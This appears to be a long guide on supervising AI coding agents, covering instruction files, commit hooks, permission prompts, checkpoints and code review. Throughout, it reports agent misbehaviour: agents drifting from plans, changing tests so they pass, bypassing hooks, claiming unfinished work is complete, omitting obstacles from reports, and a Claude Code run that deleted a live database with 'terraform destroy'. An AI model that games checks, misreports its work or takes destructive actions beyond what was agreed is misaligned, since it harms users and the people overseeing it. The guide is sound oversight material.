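Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. The company infers that many people approve single actions by reflex and look at plans more closely.

That may be true, but the gap could also arise if people paid equal attention to both. Most single requests are for routine commands that should be approved. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is reason enough to reject it. Rejection is also a normal part of drafting. A developer who sends back three versions and accepts the fourth has a 75% rejection rate but may still be satisfied.

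The 39% shows that people use plan approval to change the work, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read the plans they accept. Researchers could measure that by planting errors in plans and counting how many people notice. Anthropic's article describes such an experiment with single commands, but not with plans.

### Standing instructions and enforced rules

Developers put requirements that apply to every task in a standing instruction file so they don't have to repeat them in each specification. This file is commonly called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, and the agent receives it along with the task. The file might list the tests to run, the libraries to avoid and a rule against writing customers' passwords to a log.

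Such a file is easy to write and can cover matters of judgement, but the agent may not follow it. A forum user complained that agents weigh written guidance against everything else and drop it without saying so when they have a lot of text to deal with. Agents may also follow a file that is out of date. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex using an outdated instruction file. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed the file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. If the shop later allows ten login attempts and nobody updates the file that says five, an agent may well change it back.

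An automated check can enforce a rule regardless of what the agent has read. Geoffrey Huntley, a programmer whom Willison quotes, wanted agents to use his diagnostics library, shared code for recording what a program does. He expected agents to drift from an instruction in AGENTS.md, so he wrote a commit hook, a program that runs whenever someone tries to record a save point in Git. If the hook finds code in the diff that bypasses the library, it blocks the commit and returns a message telling the agent to use the library.

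For the login task, a hook could block the commit if it changes any file not listed in the specification. The hook could not check whether the wording of a refusal would confuse customers, so that check belongs in the instructions or in a human review.

Hooks on a developer's own computer also can't guarantee that a rule is enforced. The programmer jyn points out in *pre commit hooks are fundamentally broken* that a colleague may not have installed the hook, may have an old version, or may skip it with a standard Git option. An agent that can run Git commands could use the same option. A team that depends on a rule should therefore run the check again before merging a change, on a server that the agent can't alter.

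The case for enforcement is strongest for stop rules. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects, which included books as well as software. Each task listed the files the agent could change. A coordinating agent checked the project folder after each group of tasks and had instructions to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks. The agents doing the tasks had behaved well, and most of the undeclared changes came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from other software. But the coordinating agent stopped in only four of the 11 cases, despite its instructions.

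The paper also cites a study in which some agents worked in a loop with a limit stated only in the prompt. One ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30. An ordinary program that counted the rounds would have stopped the loop at 30.

### When the agent departs from the plan

An agent can start from a good plan and still depart from it. Forum users reported agents that made up success criteria, changed them along the way, or added work nobody had requested. One wrote that in a long session with many corrections, the agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions".

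In the shop, an old test might fail because it enters six wrong passwords in a row and then logs in. The agent could make it pass by changing the six to a four. That may be the right change, but the developer should decide, because the old test could reflect a promise to customers. The specification therefore forbids edits to existing tests, and a hook can enforce this.

Smaller steps also help, especially if each has a clear end. One developer writes one line before the agent begins: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Anything else is then outside the task. Reminders are useful in long runs. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations and improved success.

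The supervisor can also lose track by treating the plan as proof of what the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that at least five of their 17 developers relied on the plan when they reviewed finished work. One developer looks at the plan and the final result and doesn't care what the agent did in between. This habit is understandable, because a plan is much quicker to read than the code, and people who have spent an hour improving a plan expect the agent to follow it.

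But the agent wrote the plan before it did the work, so the finished code may not match it. Suppose the plan for the login limit puts the count in the shared database. The agent has trouble creating the new table, stores the count in each server's memory instead, and mentions this only briefly in its log. The plan still looks right, but acceptance test 4 or the diff would reveal the change, so the supervisor needs at least one of these when checking the finished code.

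### The case for short prompts

Not everyone thinks detailed specifications are worth the trouble. In *What Changed Since May* (2025), Peter Steinberger, a programmer who publishes as steipete, wrote that he used to dictate long, elaborate prompts, but that they became much shorter with Codex. Often he sends a partial screenshot with two words such as "fix padding". He rarely has a complete picture of what he wants at the start, so he builds something, plays with it and gets ideas for the next version.

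Steinberger once used a two-sentence prompt to have Codex convert a core part of VibeTunnel, a program for using a computer's command line remotely, into another programming language. The agent worked for more than five hours and delivered a working conversion. Two sentences were probably enough because the existing program already showed what the new one had to do. Steinberger also uses his older projects this way, telling the agent to look at one and do the same in another.

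He still does some planning. For a new feature, he discusses the options with the agent and lets it explore the code before telling it to build. He says he no longer reads most of the code but knows how the parts fit together. He usually works alone, and concedes that some of his habits would not work in a larger team.

Faster models make trying things out more attractive, because when the agent answers in seconds, testing an idea can take less time than describing it. In a 2026 talk at an AI Engineer conference, Sarah Chieng described writing one huge prompt for a whole feature as a habit from the days of slow code generation. Faster generation only helps, though, if the developer can tell whether the result is right.

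One team on Reddit, quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, found that working from specifications used two to three times as much AI text processing and took about twice as long as direct prompting. After months, the team could not prove that its code had improved. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* did find that projects with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs and less complex code. But the correlations were weak, at about −0.2, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, and careful teams may write both better specifications and better code.

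Most practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues therefore choose case by case. They write specifications mainly for large new features and prompt the agent directly for bugs, prototypes and one-off scripts. Whether the developer would notice a mistake matters more than the size of the task, though size is a convenient guide. Short prompts suit work such as the shop's wish-list page, where the developer can see at once what is wrong and have it changed. They also suit people who are still working out what they want, who can use a prototype to find out and then write a specification for the final version.

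The login limit is a small change, but it is still worth a page of specification. A developer who tested it by typing five wrong passwords would see it working and not notice that the second server was keeping its own count.

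## Placing checkpoints and stepping in during a run

During a run, an agent can pause for its supervisor at a permission prompt for a single action or at a checkpoint, a planned point where the agent shows its work or waits for a human decision. In the shop's login task, the agent might raise 30 permission prompts for commands that search files, run tests or create a table in a test database. The developer could instead plan two checkpoints, one after the agent designs the table and one before the change goes to the live shop.

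Permission prompts are meant to stop harmful actions, whereas checkpoints let the supervisor decide whether the agent is still taking the right approach. A developer can approve 30 harmless commands and still get a login limit that counts attempts separately on each server instead of across all of them.

### An experiment with permission prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its automated check with people who approve each action themselves. It published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the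 text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. Both the testers and auto mode allowed about one command in ten.

The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through them quickly.

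The 13.6% may not hold for developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose customer database is at stake may read more carefully. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

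Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some of the missing figures for a previous version. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code.

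Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to modes, and a language model graded the harm.

The results suggest that a long series of mostly harmless prompts gives weak protection against a rare dangerous one. The experiment provides much less evidence about a person who sees one prompt a day and knows that it matters.

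### Approval habits

Many developers approve commands in advance so that they see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain commands. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule allows almost anything, including deleting files, because the agent can write a program to do it.

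Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers were least careful about access to the internet and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review, and most careful about letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%.

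Approving a familiar, low-risk action without checking it can be sensible, and someone who does so for one type of action may check the other six closely. But reviewing the code afterwards can't make up for a bad approval, because a command that deletes data or sends it elsewhere may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs looked more closely at four of the seven types of action, including commands that delete things. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff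 gives people something concrete to check. An approval prompt might work better if it listed the files or records that a command would change, but the survey didn't test this.

### Pausing at milestones

In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to ask for pauses where agents had gone wrong before. Of those who had stepped in because a run took too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check in when a run took more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

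The usual reasons for stepping in also favour checkpoints over permission prompts. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Someone who sees one command at a time can easily miss a wrong approach, because each command may be reasonable on its own.

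After the developer approves the plan for the login limit, a good first checkpoint would be when the agent has written only the new table and the tests. The developer can check in two minutes that both servers will use the same count, and if they won't, the agent has little to redo. The second checkpoint comes before anyone adds the table to the live database, because a mistake there could stop customers from logging in.

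Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested whether checking an agent's work partway through a run saves time. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When people checked only at the end and found a fault, they went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked this. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

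In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. A mathematical model determined where to place the intermediate checks, based on how often the agent made errors and how long people took to find them. With these checks, people averaged 229 seconds per task, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end. Four out of five preferred the intermediate checks.

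Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. This is a good reason to put the first checkpoint early, when a misunderstanding has had little time to spread.

The tasks weren't programming, though, and they took minutes rather than hours. Six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error. Stopping an agent midway would help less if it made fewer errors.

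### An agent that learns when to ask

Planning checkpoints by hand takes effort, and developers don't always know beforehand where they will want one. *Hedwig*, a prototype coding agent published in May 2026, tries to learn from its user where to place them. Its designers surveyed 21 programmers, nearly all with at least eight years of experience. Eleven preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

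Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on changing the live system's settings. It then scores each proposed action on 13 properties, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the designers' demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for inspection after the run. If the score is below 0.20, Hedwig pauses for the developer's approval and shows a short explanation.

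Each decision the developer makes adjusts the scoring. If the shop's developer approves five changes to a file of helper functions, Hedwig will prompt them less often about that file, and if they refuse three changes to the login code, it will prompt them more often about that code. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest.

The designers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 file changes. For an invented cautious developer, another language model judged that four of the changes needed a human decision. Hedwig asked about all four and two more. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. An invented permissive developer wanted questions only about sensitive changes, such as those to security or authentication, and the judging model found none. Claude Code asked no questions and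 Hedwig asked four. Each was run only once, and Hedwig had already trained on invented decisions, so the comparison mainly illustrates the design. The designers have not yet tested Hedwig with real developers.

Hedwig asks fewer questions of people who approve at least 90% of actions, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts on average. If many of them approve by reflex, Hedwig would treat their inattention as trust and ask even fewer questions. It also records how carefully people review changes, which may help. The fixed rules don't depend on approval habits, so a developer can use them for the actions that matter most.

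### How long to let an agent work between checks

Some tasks have no obvious milestones. An agent may spend hours looking for the cause of a rare fault, and the supervisor has to decide how often to check its progress. A simple calculation can help. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a check costs *c* minutes and the agent takes wrong turns at an average rate of *r* per minute. A supervisor who checks every *T* minutes loses time in two ways. The checks cost *c/T* minutes for each minute of agent work. A wrong turn happens, on average, halfway between two checks, so the agent wastes *T*/2 minutes before the supervisor notices. The total is

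```
time lost per minute of work = c/T + r × T/2
```

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. Multiplied together, the two parts always give *cr*/2, whatever the interval, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

```
best interval T = √(2c/r)
```

If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent takes one wrong turn in 180 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes. The table compares it with other intervals.

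| Interval between checks | Checking, per hour of agent work | Wasted work, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30.0 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 31.7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| 42 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 14.1 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| 180 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 30.0 minutes | 31.7 minutes |

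The supervisor doesn't need to check exactly every 42 minutes, since checking every half hour or every hour adds only about a minute. Nobody knows the rate of wrong turns precisely, but a rough count from last week's runs is enough to choose the interval.

A better agent needs fewer checks, but the best interval between them grows slowly. If wrong turns become four times rarer, the interval only doubles, to about 85 minutes, because in the formula it grows with the square root of the time between wrong turns.

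John Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gives a formula for how often a long computer job should save its state so that a failure doesn't force it to start again. On one IBM machine, saving took 15 seconds and a failure occurred about every 14.7 hours, so the formula put the best interval at 21 minutes.

Young assumed that failures occur at random and are noticed at once. The job then has to repeat the work done since the last save, which averages half the interval between saves. A coding agent's mistake usually goes unnoticed until the next check, so the wasted work is what the agent did after the mistake. This still averages half an interval, provided the supervisor can find where the work went wrong and keep everything before that point.

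If the agent has to redo the whole interval, a wrong turn wastes twice as much time and the best interval falls to √(*c/r*), or 30 minutes in this example. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses this case for computers whose data errors stay hidden until a check finds them.

The calculation makes some other assumptions that can fail in practice:

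- Every check finds every wrong turn. A supervisor who only glances at a summary will miss some.
- Wrong turns are equally likely throughout the run. If the specification is vague, they probably cluster at the beginning, so the first check should come sooner.
- A check takes the same time however much work there is to read. If reading time grows in proportion to the work, the total reading is the same at any interval. In that case *c* should include only the fixed cost of each check, such as remembering what the agent was doing.
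- A wrong turn costs nothing but time. The formula can't say when to check an agent that might delete customer records. That action needs its own checkpoint, however rarely the agent gets it wrong.

### Signs that a run is going wrong

An agent can go wrong long before the next planned check. Experienced users interrupt their agents more often than new users do, so it is useful to know what they might look for.

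An unusually long run is one sign of trouble. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they watched for long running times and many rounds of conversation. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started to do "Things I didn't even ask". Those agents were from mid-2025, and newer ones can work for hours without trouble, so a fixed time limit is less useful than an estimate for the task. If the developer expects the login change to take 15 minutes, it makes sense to check on the agent after 30.

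Repeated attempts are another sign that the user may need to step in. An agent that has tried to fix the same test three times may be missing a fact that it can't find in the code. Auto mode similarly goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

The scope of the work may also grow. If the developer listed three files in the specification and Git shows changes in nine, the developer has reason to ask why. The list of changed files shows this without the developer having to read any code. A sudden change of method deserves the same attention, especially if the agent replaces several small steps with one large one.

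People don't always act on unexpected results. In three trials of the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, participants noticed an unexpected result but failed to find the original error. The agent had kept working, and they had expected it to correct itself. Agents often correct themselves, so it is reasonable to wait for one more attempt, but not indefinitely.

### Ways to step in

Suppose the agent working on the login limit has stored the count in each server's memory. A test with two servers fails, so the agent starts building a system for the servers to share their counts. The developer can respond in several ways.

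| Intervention | When it makes sense | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | The agent has only just made the mistake, and one sentence about the shared database will correct it | The earlier reasoning stays in the text that the model works from |
| Stop the run | The developer needs time to see what has changed | Half-finished changes remain in the code |
| Return to a save point | The tests are good, but the work after them is not | It restores only what the save point covers |
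| Restart with a corrected specification | The agent has built a lot on a wrong assumption | The new run has to read the code again |
| Take over by hand | The remaining fault is small, or the developer can fix it faster than explain it | The developer has to understand the code first |

Sending the agent a message is the easiest way to step in, but it often fails once the agent is thoroughly confused. A developer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that even with the right information, the agent "doesn't get back on track". He had to stop it, update the prompt and start again. Another participant also found corrections during a run inefficient and unreliable. Two developers' accounts from 2025 are weak evidence for how today's agents behave, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues from August and September 2026, 37% of respondents said they often restarted sessions that had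 become too long or confused.

A likely reason is that the model works from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. After a correction, the conversation still contains an hour of reasoning about how the two servers can exchange counts. A new session starts without that reasoning. Before starting one, the developer should find out why the agent went wrong, or the next run may repeat the mistake. Here, adding one line to the specification would be enough: "Keep the count in the shared database, not in server memory."

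Save points make restarting easier. Some tools call them checkpoints, which can be confusing because they store the code without requiring anyone to make a decision. In Anthropic's example for its own tools, one prompt reorganises a file and the next adds tests. The user can return to the state before the second prompt, which undoes the tests but keeps the reorganised file.

*Checkpoints*, from the documentation for Cline, another coding agent, describes a feature that saves the project's files after every edit or command. It suggests letting the agent work quickly and undoing its mistakes instead of reviewing each change before approval. Restoring a checkpoint in Cline keeps the conversation, which is useful when the agent has made a small mistake. If the conversation itself has confused the agent, the developer also needs to start a new session.

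Save points don't cover every change an agent makes. In Claude Code, they cover edits Claude makes with its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that they don't cover changes made by shell commands. If Claude runs a command that deletes a file, the save point won't bring it back. A Git commit made before the run can restore the file if Git was tracking it. The claim in Cline's documentation that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero" is true only of mistakes in the project's files.

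### How an agent deleted a live database

Several of these problems combined in February 2026, when Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the community, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev manages his servers and databases on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with a program called Terraform. Terraform lists everything it has created in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform runs as if nothing exists yet. `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the file.

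The events took place over about an hour on a Thursday evening:

1. Grigorev was moving a new website to AWS and decided to add it to the setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He was using a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. When Claude ran Terraform, it began to create everything a second time. Grigorev saw the long list of new items, asked why there were so many, and stopped it.
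3. He told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those, using Amazon's own commands. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new laptop and pointed Claude to it, so that it could compare the two sets.
4. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude reported that it couldn't finish the deletion as planned and would use `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers, and the automatic backups disappeared with them.

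Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours later. One table had more than 1.9 million rows.

The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blamed for the loss, explains the duplicates but not the whole loss. With the laptop's own state file, the final command should have removed only duplicates. It became dangerous when the old state file, which Grigorev had supplied to make the clean-up safer, replaced the laptop's.

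A permission prompt for `terraform destroy` would probably not have saved the database, because Grigorev already knew that Claude was about to run the command and agreed with the reason. The prompt would have shown the same two words whether the state file listed a few duplicates or the entire platform. A check every 42 minutes could have helped only if it had fallen between steps 4 and 5. Reviewing the website's code afterwards would have been too late.

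A pause before any deletion, with a list of what Terraform is about to delete, would very likely have caught the mistake. Terraform can print this list without deleting anything. The list would have included the course database, and Grigorev had spotted a suspiciously long list earlier that evening. The change of method in step 5 was also a natural moment to ask for a deletion list.

Auto mode might also have blocked the command, but it is hard to be sure. Grigorev had asked Claude to delete duplicates, and the automated check's typical mistake is to treat a request like that as permission for a bigger action.

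In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he teaches Terraform and knows this project so well that applying changes to it "feels natural". But he didn't know that the state file had recently been swapped. His general knowledge of the system may even have made the command seem less alarming.

He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. His agents no longer run Terraform commands; he reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform can't delete, and an automatic job restores one every night to check that it works.

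Finally, he switched on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. This safeguard works even when no one is paying attention. An agent with enough access could still switch it off, but that would take a separate step that is much harder to mistake for routine cleanup.

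## Reviewing the finished work

When the agent finishes the login limit, it reports that the feature is complete and all tests pass, and the developer must decide whether to merge the change. The report is a useful guide to the work but weak evidence that it is correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but incorrect.

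Newer models still leave things out of their reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its newest models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. In the shop, an agent that can't start a second server might skip the two-server test and report that all tests passed, which would be true only of the tests it ran.

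Code that works may still not be good enough to merge. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, at 49.1%, so even the best model often produces work that a maintainer would send back. A supervisor may need to reject a smaller share of routine changes, because a benchmark needs tasks that some models fail.

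### A review in five steps

It makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least effort, because a failure there sends the work back before anyone has read much code. A reviewer can work in this order:

1. Compare the result with the specification, point by point.
2. Run the software and try the cases that matter most.
3. Read the tests and look for what they leave out.
4. Read the parts of the diff where a mistake would do the most harm.
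5. Look for work nobody requested and for needless complexity.

Suppose the login change adds 240 lines in four files, but the specification allowed changes to only three. The fourth file needs an explanation. The developer looks for the code and the test behind each of the seven acceptance tests and finds nothing for the last, which requires a password reset to lift the block. An AI reviewer can make this comparison first. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a review policy with separate passes for bugs, for security, and for agreement with the specification and plan. A person responsible for that part of the code still has to approve the change.

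Next, the developer starts two copies of the shop that share a test database. The developer enters three wrong passwords in one copy and two in the other, then tries the right password in both. Both copies should refuse it. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the agent's report or its tests. It also shows the developer what a blocked customer sees, which might be a message that doesn't say how long to wait.

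The developer reviews the tests third. The agent may have written the two-server test so that both "servers" run inside one program and share its memory. That test would pass even if the real servers kept separate counts. To check for this flaw, the developer can temporarily move the count into memory and see whether the test fails.

The developer also needs to think of cases that have no test. David R. MacIver (2026), a programmer, did this for a change to a testing library that he probably couldn't have written himself. He went through the ways it could go wrong, made sure there were tests for them, and found a few cases that neither he nor Claude had considered. For the login limit, one such case is capitalization. If the shop treats "Anna" and "anna" as the same customer but counts their wrong passwords separately, an attacker gets five more guesses for each capitalization of the address.

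Then the developer turns to the diff, starting with the 30 or so lines that decide whether to refuse a login. They might work like this:

```
failures = count_recent_failures(email)
if failures >= 5: refuse
if the password is wrong: record_failure(email)
```

This looks right, and it passes every test because the tests send one password at a time. But an attacker can send 200 guesses at once. Many of those requests will read the count before the first failures reach the database, so the limit won't stop them. The usual fix is to lock the customer's database entry so that each attempt waits for the one before it. A developer who has seen this kind of bug can spot it in three lines of code, while someone clicking through the login page would almost certainly miss it.

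Finally, the fourth file contains a settings page for changing the number of attempts. Nobody asked for it, and anyone who breaks into a staff account could use it to switch off the limit. The agent has also added an error handler that treats a failed database request as zero wrong passwords, so a database fault would silently disable the limit. Models tend to write such overly defensive code, according to ezyang (2025), a programmer's blog. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often saw over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

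The developer sends the faults back to the agent and reviews the next version. If they record a save point first, Git can show just the lines changed since the last review. They should still rerun all the tests.

### How much code a person can read

Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) recommends reading no more than 500 lines an hour, because reviewers who go faster miss many more faults. It draws on a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. At 500 lines an hour, the 240-line login change takes about half an hour to review and a 1,000-line change takes two hours.

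Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. That is enough time to read 3,000 to 5,000 lines, or three to five changes of 1,000 lines each. If every change needs two corrections and the reviewer rereads the whole change after each one, the reviewer can finish only one or two changes a week.

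An agent can write large amounts of code in minutes. Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* that reading code used to be quicker than writing it, so experienced engineers could keep up with their juniors' output without special effort. Human reading speed hasn't changed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

More than half of the same respondents found large changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. A beginner's faulty code often looks clumsy, so the reviewer knows to slow down, but an agent's faulty code may look as neat as the rest.

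### How reviewers choose what to read

Reviewers who can't read everything have to choose what to review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of respondents had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, and 41% decided at the start whether to review a change in depth, wait for the author to do more work on it, or skip it. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent.

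Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it, so a colleague with a good record got a lighter review. This works badly when the reviewer doesn't know how much of the change the colleague has read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's. Others described authors who, when asked about a decision, could only answer that the AI had done it that way.

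An author can save the reviewer much of this work. When Newman and colleagues asked which measures helped most, respondents most often chose having authors check their own changes before requesting review, followed by giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. For the login limit, the developer could note that they had tried two servers by hand and read the lines that refuse a login, but had not read the code that creates the table, so the reviewer knows where to start. These are opinions, though, and the researchers didn't measure whether such reviews found more faults.

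Some ways of saving time carry more risk. Besides relying on the plan, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results are easier to review than code. Another argued that developers can treat the code as "a complete black box" if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture exactly what the product's designers want.

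That condition is hard to meet. The developer in the shop approved seven sensible acceptance tests, but none of them sends two guesses at once. Tests give good evidence about the cases they cover and very little about others. They are even weaker evidence if the agent wrote them alongside the code.

Other developers relied on a quick look. One read the name and inputs of every function before sharing code and, if a function seemed out of place, asked the agent whether it was needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. These are good ways to find missing or unnecessary parts. They would not reveal the fault in the login limit, though, because its parts are all present and properly connected but the timing is wrong.

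Developers also tended to trust agents more in fields they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Reviewers who can't tell good code from bad will catch few mistakes by reading it, so they would do better to spend the time trying out the program or to ask someone who knows the language.

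### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

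The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. Automated review filled most of the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
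| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which is still short. If all 44 monthly pull requests were that length, a colleague could read them in five and a half hours. But a few very large changes probably account for much of the code, and reviewers also need time to work out what each change is for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said that at least half the time, the pull requests they had recently reviewed were too large. Asking agents for smaller changes may therefore help more than asking people to read faster, provided each change makes sense on its own.

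Human review has declined more in some parts of the industry than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. The share for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

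At the company He et al. studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly even as human review decreased. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a coarse measure. If the login limit locked out every customer, someone would notice within the hour and revert it, but a failure to stop simultaneous guesses could remain in place for years. A developer who found that fault would probably fix it without reverting the change, so it wouldn't be counted. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't show up as a revert either.

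If a team merges twice as many changes and still reverts 2% of them, it has twice as many reverts to deal with. Reverts per developer at the company did rise, although more slowly than the number of pull requests. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and maintainability. They also describe the company as a favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

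### From more code to more releases

Developers can merge twice as many changes without delivering twice as much software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work independently together increased commits (sets of changes saved in Git) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%. Releases, which are packaged versions of a program with a version number and a list of changes, rose by only 30%.

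Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, including review. They use a model to estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort in these later stages, on a scale where 0 means extra code is useless without extra human work. Their estimate is 0.25, so as an agent writes more code, each addition contributes less unless people do their part faster.

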